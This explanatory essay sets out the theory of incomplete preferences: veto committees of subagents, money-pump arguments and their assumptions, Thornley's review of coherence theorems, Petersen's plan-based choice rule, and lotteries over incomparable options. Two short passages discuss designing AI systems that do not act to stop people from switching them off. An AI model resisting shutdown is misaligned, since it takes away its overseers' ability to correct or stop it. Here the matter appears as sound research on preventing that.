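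We could still number the options so that the agent's preferred option in any pair has the higher number. For example, plain could be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. Economists call this a Richter–Peleg representation, the subject of *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025). But swapping pepperoni's and mushroom's numbers would work equally well. Wentworth objects that the numbers make the lack of a preference between the two look like a preference we have not yet discovered, when some systems really do keep whichever option they have.

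### How the committee works

Suppose one subagent cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom. Each gives a pizza a utility of 1 if it has the topping that subagent cares about and 0 if it does not. The pairs of utilities are then (0, 0) for plain, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both.

| Proposed swap | Pepperoni subagent | Mushroom subagent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
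| Plain for pepperoni | +1 | 0 | Accepted |
| Pepperoni for mushroom | −1 | +1 | Vetoed |
| Mushroom for pepperoni | +1 | −1 | Vetoed |
| Mushroom for both | +1 | 0 | Accepted |

The committee prefers B to A exactly when B gives every subagent at least as much utility as A and gives at least one subagent more. Each swap to a preferred option therefore raises the sum of the subagents' utilities, so no series of such swaps can lead back to the starting option or to a worse version of it.

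The veto is essential. If each of the three people who voted in a cycle on Mr. S.'s jobs had a veto, at least one of them would block each swap, and they would keep whichever job they started with.

Wentworth generalises this by drawing preferences as a directed graph, with an arrow from A to B if the agent prefers B to A. The construction works whenever the graph is finite and has no cycles.

1. Take two options, A and B, with no chain of arrows from either to the other. Adding an arrow from A to B cannot create a cycle.
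2. Sort all the options into one ranking in which every arrow points upwards. To do this, put an option that no arrow leads to at the bottom, remove it from the graph and repeat. The result is a subagent that agrees with all the agent's preferences and ranks B above A.
3. Do the same with an arrow from B to A. This gives a second subagent, which ranks A above B. Together the two block a swap in either direction.
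4. Repeat this for every gap.

With n options there are at most n(n − 1)/2 gaps, so n(n − 1) subagents are always enough. The smallest sufficient number is the order dimension of the preferences. It is 1 if there are no gaps and 2 for the pizza agent. With infinitely many options it can be infinite.

Some preferences need many subagents to represent them. Suppose an agent chooses among 20 pizzas, ten with a single topping and ten with all but one of the same ten toppings, and prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the other's toppings and more. It prefers "everything but olives" to "only ham", but has a preferential gap between "everything but olives" and "only olives". For each topping, this gap requires a subagent that ranks the "only" pizza above the "everything but" pizza. No subagent can do this for both olives and ham, because its ranking would be circular: "only olives" above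 "everything but olives", above "only ham", above "everything but ham", above "only olives". The committee therefore needs ten members, one for each topping.

One reader of the essay worried that the committee could need more members than the world has atoms. A world of N atoms with two states each has 2ᴺ possible states, so this would eventually happen if the order dimension, the number of members needed, grew faster than the logarithm of the number of options. Another reader replied that human preferences probably have a simpler structure, since people care about a limited range of things.

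The construction also assumes that an agent willing to swap C for B and B for A will swap C for A directly. Wentworth's definition includes this assumption, because it counts an agent as preferring A to C whenever a chain of arrows leads from C to A. An agent could refuse the direct swap without ever trading in a circle, but no veto committee can behave this way, because members who accept both steps have no reason to veto the direct swap.

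### Staying put

The committee's protection depends on keeping what it has when it has no preference between two options. If the pizza agent swapped freely between such options, it might trade pepperoni and a penny for mushroom, then mushroom for pepperoni alone, and lose the penny. Mandler (2025), in the introduction to *Economics without Preferences*, gives the same argument for refusing trades between options one cannot compare. On this account, attachment to the status quo is a sensible precaution, though behavioural economists often treat it as a bias.

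The difference between a preference gap and indifference shows up only over several trades. In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009), Mandler argues that an agent can safely make any series of trades among options it is indifferent between, but can end up worse off by trading across gaps.

Staying put gives no guidance to an agent that has neither pizza and must choose one. In reply to this objection, Wentworth said that the preferences leave the choice open, so it depends on details of the system that the preferences do not describe. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) had already derived a fuller rule for finite sets of options from assumptions about how people choose. Under this rule, an agent that starts with nothing picks the option with the highest total. An agent that already has something does the same,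 but considers only options at least as good as what it has on every criterion.

Suppose the pepperoni subagent assigns its topping a utility of 2 instead of 1. An agent with no pizza then chooses pepperoni over mushroom, but an agent that already has mushroom keeps it. The totals depend on the units in which each subagent measures utility, so the rule requires the weights in Harsanyi's theorem, which a veto committee otherwise doesn't need.

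People behave somewhat like this. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, which Masatlioglu and Ok cite, almost half of the participants who started with neither of two goods chose the first, but about 90 per cent of those who were given the first kept it. Other economists have questioned how to interpret such experiments, and people could be reluctant to trade for reasons other than a gap.

### New York, Boston and hidden state

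Wentworth reads gaps this way mainly because doing so can accommodate path-dependent preferences, which vary with how the agent reached its present state. Someone might prefer New York to Boston if they have just come from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York if they have come from Philadelphia. These preferences look inconsistent to an observer who sees only the traveller's current city.

The remedy is to include the starting point in the description of the state, so that each city becomes two states. The traveller prefers "New York from DC" to "Boston from DC", and "Boston from Philadelphia" to "New York from Philadelphia". They have no preference between states with different starting points, because they cannot now change where they started. The starting point is a hidden state, an internal variable that affects the agent's choices but that the agent cannot trade.

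A committee of two can represent these preferences.

| State | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| New York from DC | 4 | 2 |
| Boston from DC | 3 | 1 |
| Boston from Philadelphia | 2 | 4 |
| New York from Philadelphia | 1 | 3 |

The first subagent always prefers to have come from DC, and the second from Philadelphia. Nothing in the story suggests that any part of the traveller has either preference, and the rankings serve only to block swaps that could never happen.

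Splitting states can also hide a loss. If we count the number of trades Mr. S. has made as part of his state, he never returns to the same state. His preferences then contain no cycle, even though he has paid $75 to end up in the job he started with. When a reader suggested that an agent could notice a cycle and stop, Wentworth answered that the agent's memory is a hidden state, so a committee can represent this agent too. But the agent may still have paid to go round the cycle once.

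Economists face a similar problem when they treat one person with different possessions as several agents. Mandler (2004) points out in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* that this makes many claims about preferences impossible to test, and that we can no longer judge whether a decision made the person better or worse off. To avoid this, we need a way to compare outcomes across different histories, such as the money the agent has left. The lack of cycles in the split graph is not enough to show that nobody has exploited the agent.

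### A market without a utility function

Wentworth's most important example of hidden state is a financial market. Contrary to a common assumption, he argued, a market nobody can exploit need not act as if it maximised a utility function, because its choices also depend on how wealth is divided among the traders.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, illustrates this with two traders, Alice and Bob, who own peppers and mushrooms. Alice ranks holdings of p peppers and m mushrooms by p²m, and Bob ranks them by pm². If a mushroom costs three peppers, Alice wants to keep two thirds of her wealth in peppers and Bob wants to keep one third. The dialogue's figures swap the traders' holdings at this price, so the table uses new ones.

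| | Alice is richer | Bob is richer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's holdings | 1,200 peppers, 200 mushrooms | 600 peppers, 100 mushrooms |
| Bob's holdings | 300 peppers, 200 mushrooms | 600 peppers, 400 mushrooms |
| Market total | 1,500 peppers, 400 mushrooms | 1,200 peppers, 500 mushrooms |

Both columns have the same price and the same total wealth, worth 2,700 peppers. If both traders started with wealth worth 900 peppers, a run of good deals for one or the other could lead to either column.

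If an outsider offers the first market 110 mushrooms for 300 peppers, Alice and Bob refuse, because they cannot divide the trade without leaving at least one of them worse off. A utility function over the market's totals would therefore have to rank 1,500 peppers and 400 mushrooms above 1,200 peppers and 500 mushrooms. But the second market refuses an offer of 330 peppers for 100 mushrooms, which would require the opposite ranking. So no single utility function over totals fits both markets.

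No outsider can exploit either market through a cycle of trades, because each trader vetoes any trade that would leave them worse off. This assumes that Alice and Bob have already made every trade they want with each other. If they have not, a middleman can profit by buying from one and selling to the other, and both will willingly trade with him.

Wentworth wrote that economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent, but some readers doubted that the term means this. Economists use the term in several senses. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) distinguishes a "positive" representative consumer, whose preferences explain a group's total demand, from a "normative" one, whose preferences also measure the group's welfare. William Gorman showed in 1953 that total demand depends only on total income, regardless of how it is divided, if and only if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the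 same way, which Alice and Bob would not.

In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) asked whether a group can have a representative whose utility function is of the same type as its members'. They found that if each person has their own holdings, this is possible only when utility is linear in those holdings. Wentworth's question is different, because a group could have a utility function of a different type from its members'.

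The result closest to Wentworth's claim concerns people who, like Alice and Bob, each divide their spending among goods in the same proportions whatever their income. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, explain that the total demand of such a group matches that of a single consumer whose preferences may depend on how income is divided among the group. In the first column, the market spends five ninths of its wealth on peppers, as one consumer with suitable preferences would. In the second, it spends four ninths, which matches a consumer with different preferences. Wentworth is therefore right that one utility function over totals cannot describe this market across different divisions of wealth, though a utility function can describe it for any fixed division.

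Soares suggests describing outcomes by who holds what, so that the market might value a pepper for Alice differently from a pepper for Bob. In the dialogue, Wentworth replies that this still leaves gaps. Alice vetoes a trade in which she loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Bob vetoes a trade in which Alice gains three peppers and he loses two mushrooms. Yet both trades together would leave Alice two peppers richer and Bob no worse off. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth retracted his conclusion, arguing that capable subagents would make contracts to obtain such gains.

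### Whether the subagents are really there

An agent may make the same swaps as a committee without containing one. Suppose an agent has a single utility function that gives plain pizza 0, pepperoni 10, mushroom 10 and both toppings 20. Switching takes effort, so the agent makes a swap only if it gains more than 5. It accepts and refuses the same swaps among the four pizzas as Wentworth's committee, and it also ignores an extra penny. Mandler describes another possibility, a person who has several reasonable ways of weighing the options and changes course only when all of them agree.

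Even if there is a committee, we can't tell from the swaps which subagents are on it. The general construction gives the pizza agent two subagents. From worst to best, one ranks the options plain, mushroom, pepperoni, both, and the other ranks them plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both. These subagents like both toppings and differ only over which is better, yet they veto the same swaps as two subagents that care about one topping each. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, avoids picking one committee by describing the set of all utility functions that fit the agent's preferences.

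One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that if committees can represent almost anything, calling something a committee may not tell us much. Wentworth replied that having no cycles is a severe restriction. He compared it to the rule that moving an electron between two points in an electric field takes the same energy by every route, a rule that most conceivable fields would violate.

The theory rules out most patterns of preference, as the ten cities from the previous section show. For each of the 45 pairs, an agent might prefer either city or have a gap, which allows 3⁴⁵ patterns. If no subagent is indifferent between two cities, veto committees can produce about 6.6 trillion of these patterns, or roughly one in 450 million. But a single utility function without ties allows only 3.6 million, so it is far more useful for prediction.

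Wentworth also argued that evolution would favour real subagents. If an organism consists of utility-maximising subagents with vetoes, a mutation that alters one of them produces another such committee, which also does not go in circles. In most other designs, only a few configurations avoid going in circles, and a small mutation is likely to ruin them. He therefore conjectured that organisms will rarely evolve to behave like a committee without being structured like one.

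This argument does not favour many subagents over one. An organism that gives each option a single score, and switches only for a large enough gain, will not cycle among options either, no matter how a mutation changes the scores. Wentworth also agreed with a reader that his theory's results come mostly from the veto rather than the subagents, so the conjecture needs an explanation of how the veto evolved.

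He bet that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several optimisers negotiating than like one. A study of trades alone could not settle this claim, because it is about structure. The gap between trades and structure also matters for another reader's proposal to give an AI a subagent that vetoes any plan to stop people from switching the AI off. Wentworth answered that someone would still have to build a subagent with the goal of having the off switch work, so the veto does not remove the problem of specifying that goal.

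### Adding risk

Wentworth's construction covers only choices whose outcomes are certain. He conjectured that under uncertainty, an unexploitable agent with path-dependent preferences would behave like a committee of expected-utility maximisers that update by Bayes' rule, and called this a wide-open problem.

Economists had already solved the part of it in which everyone knows the probabilities and the preferences do not depend on the path. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy the other expected-utility axioms, but perhaps not completeness, acts like a veto committee. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) sets out the model, the agent has a set of utility functions 𝒰 and ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery L′ exactly when

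Σ L(z) u(z) ≥ Σ L′(z) u(z) for every u in 𝒰,

where L(z) is the probability of outcome z.

Committees that respond identically to offers with certain outcomes can respond differently to risky ones. Suppose an agent with pepperoni can swap it for a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of both toppings and a 20 per cent chance of plain. In the second committee below, each member assigns the options utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 according to its own preference order.

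| Committee | Subagent | Utility of pepperoni | Expected utility of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topping each | Pepperoni | 1 | 0.8 |
| One topping each | Mushroom | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both toppings | Prefers pepperoni | 2 | 2.4 |
| Both toppings | Prefers mushroom | 1 | 2.4 |

The pepperoni subagent in the first committee vetoes the swap, but everyone in the second accepts it. An observer who saw enough such choices could rule out many committees but couldn't narrow them down to one. For example, a subagent whose utilities are the average of two other members' would never cast a deciding veto, so the observer couldn't tell whether it was on the committee. If the subagents also disagree about probabilities, the committee faces the problems of combining credences that Mongin and others studied.

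## Whether incomplete preferences lead to sure loss, from 2022

A veto committee never trades in a circle because it keeps what it has whenever its members disagree. However, its preferences do not require it to do so. An agent with a preferential gap between two options prefers neither, so it may swap the one it holds for the other. Philosophers disagree about whether being free to swap exposes the agent to a sure loss.

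*There are no coherence theorems* gives the example of someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar comes with one of them. Call the egg A, the egg less $1 A−, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A− but cannot rank B against either. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a simple pump, suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang in 1997, against such preferences.

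1. The agent holds A, and the exploiter offers B for it. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The exploiter then offers A− for B. The agent again has no preference, so it may accept.

An agent that makes both swaps has paid a dollar for an egg it could have kept. But it may refuse either offer, so the pump is non-forcing. If the agent keeps the album and refuses the second swap, the exploiter has only exchanged an album for an egg, a trade he may not want.

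Rabinowicz, whose example Gustafsson reports, treats the gap as indecision between two complete rankings. From best to worst, one is B, A, A− and the other is A, A−, B. The first ranking supports the first swap and the second supports the second swap, but both rank the final result, A−, below the egg, A. If each ranking belongs to a subagent that can approve trades alone, the exploiter can trade with each in turn, as he did with the married couple. If both must approve every trade, the subagent that prefers A to B blocks the first swap.

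### A pump that makes the agent pay

To be sure of a profit, the exploiter needs an offer that the agent is required to accept. Gustafsson constructs such an offer using a series of four offers that ends as soon as the agent accepts one. The agent again starts with the egg.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | Its choice, on Gustafsson's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay $1 to keep the egg | Egg, less $1 | Egg less $2, or the album | Accepts |
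| Second: pay $2 to keep the egg | Egg, less $2 | Album | Could go either way |
| Third: swap the egg for the album | Album | Album less $1, or the egg | Would accept |
| Fourth: swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | Album, less $1 | Egg | Could go either way |

At the fourth offer, the agent has no preference, so it might choose either option. At the third, it can take the album or move on to a choice between the album less $1 and the egg. Moving on cannot get it anything it prefers to the album, and might get it something worse. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent takes the album in such a case, and I will call this the precaution principle. The same reasoning applies at the first offer. Because the agent would take the album at the third, refusing the first might lead to the egg less $2 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1. So it pays the dollar, although it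 could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers. If the preference gap remains with larger payments, the exploiter can add earlier offers and charge much more.

Gustafsson derives the precaution principle from the simpler pump with two offers. Someone who makes both swaps has acted irrationally, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. The second cannot be, because by then the egg is no longer available for free, so the first must be. Since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent actually does afterwards, the first swap is irrational even for someone who goes on to keep the album.

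The whole argument rests on ten assumptions.

| Assumption | What it says |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | An agent that has made no irrational choices takes its later choices into account and trusts itself to stay rational. |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. |
| Weak insensitivity to souring | A gap survives some slight worsening of at least one of the two options. |
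| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If a gap survives a slight worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other. |
| Decision-tree separability | Only what can still be reached bears on what it is rational to choose now. |
| Irrationality of single sourings | It is irrational to pass up X and then choose X− at the next step. |
| Rational decomposition | If a series of choices is irrational and the agent's credences and preferences are not, one of the choices is irrational. |
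| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later. |
| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences that force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all. |
| Possibility of the pump | Someone could face this series of offers. |

The assumptions about single sourings, decomposition and future choices serve only to support the precaution principle, so Gustafsson could assume that principle directly instead. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cycles. They refer there to the 2022 book and to Gustafsson's later paper "A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness".

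The precaution principle is hard to accept for an agent that knows how it breaks ties. Suppose the agent, like the veto committee, always keeps what it has when it has no preference. It then knows that it will keep the egg at the fourth offer. It can refuse every offer without going against its preferences.

Gustafsson replies that his derivation assumes nothing about the agent's credences, so it should work equally well for an agent that is certain what it will do. Certainty would help only if it were irrational to depart from the tie-breaking rule, which separability rules out. But this reply relies heavily on the assumption about single sourings. Rabinowicz describes an agent that is wrongly confident it will stop at the album. It makes both swaps and loses a dollar, but neither choice looks irrational, and the trouble seems to be a bad prediction. Gustafsson answers that if the pair of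 swaps were irrational and neither swap were, the agent could never use this to guide a choice. That may be so, but one could equally conclude that the pair is just unlucky.

The four-offer pump therefore forces the agent to pay only in a weaker sense than the upfront pump forces Mr. S. His cyclic preferences determine each of his choices once he looks ahead, whereas the owner of the egg pays only because it follows a further principle about how to deal with its own choices when its preferences don't settle them.

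Completeness would at least be less demanding than it sounds. Gustafsson thinks a complete agent needs only a method for ranking any two options when it compares them, and need not have compared every pair in advance. Similarly, a calculator has a method for working out any sum on request and does not store every answer.

### What the cited theorems say

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI researchers had long treated as settling whether incomplete preferences lead to sure loss. He found that none proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to follow dominated plans.

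| Result | What it says |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent's preferences fit some expected-utility function exactly when they obey the four axioms. |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another result that goes from axioms about preference to an expected-utility representation. |
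| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms have the structure of probabilities. |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent is open to a sure loss exactly when its credences break the probability axioms or, in the version over time, when it does not update by conditionalization. |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under probabilities that rule out none of the possible circumstances. |

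Only the Dutch book and complete class theorems concern losses or dominated policies. Dutch book theorems restrict credences but not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns choices, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent needs complete ones. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro set out to derive expected utility theory from a lack of vulnerabilities. Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity, and treats preferences without cycles as if they ranked every pair of options.

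Gustafsson's book does argue for all four axioms. Thornley objects that its conclusions depend on assumptions that may be false, and that they concern what rationality requires, while AI researchers want to know what capable systems will do. Such a system might violate a requirement of rationality without ever losing anything by it. He also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails. The argument against cycles, which comes first in the book, doesn't use completeness and so is unaffected. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore still has a reason to avoid preferences like those of Mr. S.

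### Refusing what is worse than a rejected option

Thornley proposes that agents with incomplete preferences never choose an option that is worse, by their own preferences, than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, someone who swaps the egg for the album has turned down the egg, so they refuse the egg minus $1.

He argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it uses backward induction. Suppose an agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy excludes B and the agent must take C. This goes against its preferences only if C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, and an agent using backward induction would not have turned down A when both later options were worse.

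Gustafsson replied online that this abandons decision-tree separability and amounts to resolute choice. When the agent chooses between the album and the egg less $1, he argued, it can no longer keep the egg without losing the $1. The fact that it once could have gives it no reason to refuse the egg less $1, because neither remaining option is better than the other. He added that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself support Thornley's policy, since an agent with complete preferences can avoid them too.

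I think Gustafsson is right that the rejected egg does not make the egg less $1 any worse. But the case differs from resolute choice by Mr. S., who has to turn down a job he prefers in order to keep to his plan. The egg's owner has no preference at the second offer, so it can let memory decide without going against its preferences. Separability may still be a good principle of rationality, but when the question is whether a capable system would lose money, it is enough that the system can follow the policy, even if nothing requires it to. The point about complete agents also implies that avoiding losses is no special reason to become complete.

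The policy requires the agent to remember what it has refused. Gustafsson says his objection is not about memory, but memory could easily be the practical difficulty for a composite agent. If one subagent gives up the egg and another later handles the offer for the album, the second subagent needs a record of the earlier trade.

The policy also fails in the four-offer pump if the agent expects to take the album at the third offer. At the first offer, the agent then compares the egg less $1 with the album, has no preference between them and pays the dollar. The policy allows this because the agent has not yet turned anything down, but the agent has paid for an egg it could have kept.

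Under a broader form of Gustafsson's precaution principle, an agent should not pick an option that may turn out worse than the alternative and cannot turn out better. An agent with Thornley's policy will never take the egg less $2 after refusing the egg less $1, or the album less $1 after refusing the album. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the egg or the album, and neither is worse than the egg less $1. So once the agent follows the policy, the principle that was supposed to make it pay requires it to refuse the first offer.

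### Ruling out bad plans from the start

Another remedy is to compare whole plans from the beginning. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) developed such a rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, in response to the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences lead an agent to follow a dominated plan. The question mattered to him because Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to build AI systems that are willing to be shut down.

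At each choice, the agent does the following.

1. It lists the plans it can still carry out.
2. It drops every plan that is worse than another on the list. If it is indifferent between a remaining plan and a dropped one, it drops the remaining one too, and repeats this until nothing changes.
3. If several plans are left, it drops any that it had ruled out earlier at a point when another of them was still acceptable.
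4. It picks any plan that is left and takes the next step of it.

In the two-offer pump, the agent can plan at the start to end up with the egg, the album or the egg less $1. It rules out the egg less $1 because it prefers the egg. Suppose it picks the album. At the second offer, the album and the egg less $1 both pass step 2, since neither is worse than the other. But step 3 drops the egg less $1, because the agent ruled it out at the start while the album was still acceptable. So the agent keeps the album.

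In the four-offer pump, the agent's first list also includes the egg less $2 and the album less $1. It drops all three results that involve a payment. It therefore refuses the first two offers, then either takes the album at the third or keeps the egg. This covers the case that Thornley's policy missed. The third step never makes the agent act against its preferences, because it only chooses between plans that the agent has no preference between.

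The part of step 2 about indifference matters only if preferences are not transitive. Suppose an agent prefers Z to Y, is indifferent between X and Y, and has a preferential gap between X and Z. The agent prefers neither Y nor Z to X, but step 2 drops X along with Y.

Petersen assumes Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition than transitivity. It requires that if an agent ranks each option in a chain at least as high as the next, it does not prefer the last to the first. Preferences meet this condition exactly when all their gaps can be filled to make them complete and transitive. The earlier agent, which preferred A to B and B to C but had a gap between A and C, meets it. That agent could have filled its gap safely, but under Petersen's rule it does not have to.

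For agents that meet this condition, Petersen proves different results depending on how they handle a series of choices. "Strong maximality" in the table means using step 2 without step 3.

| Kind of choice | When outcomes are certain | When outcomes are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, strong maximality | No forcing pump works, though a non-forcing one may. | No result |
| Naive, full rule | The agent never ends up with a dominated result. | It never follows a dominated plan, if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. |
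| Sophisticated, strong maximality | The agent can end up with a dominated result. | No separate result |
| Sophisticated, full rule | The agent never ends up with a dominated result. | It never follows a dominated plan, even if probabilities depend on its plans. |

Petersen omits proofs for resolute agents, which avoid dominated plans by construction.

When a sophisticated agent reaches a gap in its preferences, ordinary backward induction can't predict what it will choose. Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz that splits the problem into cases. In the two-offer pump, one case assumes the agent would keep the album at the second offer, and the other assumes it would take the egg less $1. The agent solves each case and compares the solutions. With strong maximality alone, the procedure can still go wrong in some trees, because strong maximality compares options only one choice at a time.

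The condition on probabilities for naive agents excludes problems like Newcomb's. Naive agents need this condition whether or not their preferences are complete. Petersen also restricts the analysis to agents with precise credences, and some of the proofs assume that preferences do not change between choices.

These theorems rebut the claim that preference gaps alone lead to sure loss. They do not show that agents with gaps will adopt the rule, and they leave open whether following it for long enough would make the gaps disappear from the agent's behaviour. Later work on contracts between subagents addresses that second question.

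### When a gap meets a coin toss

"Dominated" is harder to define when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent may prefer one lottery to another without preferring any particular result. This is easiest to see if we again treat the agent as a veto committee, with one subagent for each utility function in the set that represents its preferences.

The subagents can also differ in their beliefs. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms represent an agent's preferences with a convex set of expected-utility functions, in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world. At least one function in the set must separate into ordinary credences and utilities. The others need not, so it may be impossible to separate those subagents' beliefs from their values, as with the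 robot that served Alice and Bob. Because the set is convex, it also contains every weighted average of its members, so the number of subagents depends partly on whether we count those averages.

Francis and Gustafsson give an example in which someone can become a lawyer, which pays more, or a poet, which is more fulfilling. The person neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them, and a dollar more or less in either career does not change this. A fair coin decides which career they get.

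| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet, plus $1 | Lawyer, plus $1 |

The principle of stochastic dominance requires them to prefer the sweetened gamble, because it gives the same chances of slightly better versions of the same careers. A rival principle, statewise maximality, permits them not to, because whichever way the coin lands, they will not prefer what the sweetened gamble gives them to what the plain one would have given. The philosopher Caspar Hare raised this problem, called opaque sweetening, in 2010. Francis and Gustafsson side with stochastic dominance, as Ralf Bader did in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

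The main argument for statewise maximality is that we may defer to what we would prefer if we knew everything. Someone who knew how the coin had landed would not prefer the sweetened gamble, so, according to the argument, we need not prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson reply with two bets, one that pays a dollar on heads and one that pays a dollar on tails. Anyone who knew the result would prefer one bet to the other, but it does not follow that we should do so before the toss.

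They add that a stricter version of the rival principle leads to cycles. In this version, an agent prefers one gamble to another if it gives a better result in some state of the world and a worse result in none. Let A+ be a slightly better version of A. Suppose there is a gap between B and each of them, and that there are three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
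| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The agent prefers the first gamble's result to the second's in state 1 and has no preference between their results in the other two states. It prefers the second's result to the third's in state 2, and the third's to the first's in state 3. If the agent would also pay a little for each improvement, it is vulnerable to the upfront pump.

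Their positive argument tries to show that it should not matter which side of a coin goes with which prize. Suppose an agent does not care whether it gets an apple on heads and poison on tails or the reverse, and likewise does not care which side gives an orange and which gives poison. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
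| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only by exchanging poison with a fruit, so the agent is indifferent between neighbours and, by transitivity, between G1 and G4. Both of these give poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. In the other two states, one gamble gives an apple and then an orange, and the other gives them in reverse. The agent must therefore be indifferent to the order of the fruits, although it has a gap between the fruits. The same reasoning makes our would-be lawyer indifferent between the plain gamble and one with the careers reversed. The sweetened gamble is better than the reversed one whichever way the coin lands, so it is better than the plain one too. The argument relies on the sure-thing principle, that results two gambles share should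 not affect which one we prefer. Someone who rejects independence may well reject this principle too.

The dispute affects whether someone can be led into a sure loss. Suppose a person holds the plain gamble. Before the toss, an exploiter offers to swap it for one with the careers reversed, for $1, and then to reverse them again for another $1. Statewise maximality permits both swaps, since neither gives a worse result in any state. After both swaps, the person has the original gamble and $2 less. Stochastic dominance forbids the first swap. A committee with one subagent that cares about salary and another that cares about fulfilment would also reject it, because the salary subagent expects to lose $1 and the fulfilment subagent expects to gain nothing.

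### Preferring a lottery to all of its prizes

Oddly, however, the committee accepts some other lotteries even though it would veto each possible outcome if it were offered for certain. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. They have a preferential gap between keeping what they own and trading two oranges for four apples, and another between keeping what they own and trading two apples for four oranges. If a coin toss decides which trade they make, they gain one apple and one orange on average, so a subagent that cares only about apples and one that cares only about oranges both accept the lottery. But if either trade were certain, the subagent that would lose fruit it cares about would veto it.

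The lottery example violates a principle Lederman calls negative dominance, under which an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. As he puts it, the consumer will take home only one of the lottery's outcomes, not the lottery itself. Every plausible theory of complete preferences obeys the principle.

Lederman proves that agents with gaps like these cannot obey both negative dominance and independence, given some modest further assumptions. One is that more fruit is better. Another is that the consumer values a lottery over one kind of fruit at its average when the amount of the other kind is fixed. The pair (x, y) means a gain of x apples and y oranges, with losses as negative numbers.

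1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as no change, and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, a lottery that gives each of these four results with probability ¼ is also as good as no change.
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both replacements are improvements, so by independence the consumer prefers the new lottery to no change.
4. The results (0, 4) and (−4, 4) have the same number of oranges and average (−2, 4). The results (4, 0) and (4, −4) have the same number of apples and average (4, −2).
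5. By independence again, the consumer prefers an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) to no change.

This is the lottery we started with, and the consumer prefers neither of its outcomes to what they already own. The proof also works if apples and oranges are partly comparable, so that enough of one can make up for losing some of the other, as long as some trades in each direction still fall into a preference gap.

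Lederman explores giving up independence, and shows that a theory can consistently combine negative dominance with a weaker form of independence. Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance. In their example, someone chooses between a job package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and an even chance of two others, $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The lottery averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts has good reason to prefer the fixed package, even if they cannot rank it against either of the others. Francis and Gustafsson think negative dominance puts too much weight on overall rankings, when the person cares about money and time off.

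A committee of expected-utility maximisers would naturally accept the fruit lottery, because every subagent expects to gain from it. But once the lottery has been settled, an exploiter can offer to restore the consumer's original fruit for a penny. The consumer has a preferential gap between the original fruit and either result, so they may accept, and they would then have lost a penny whatever the result was. A committee that keeps what it has by default refuses this offer. So does an agent that follows Petersen's rule, because it preferred the lottery to its original holdings less a penny and so ruled out, at the start, any plan that would leave it with the latter.

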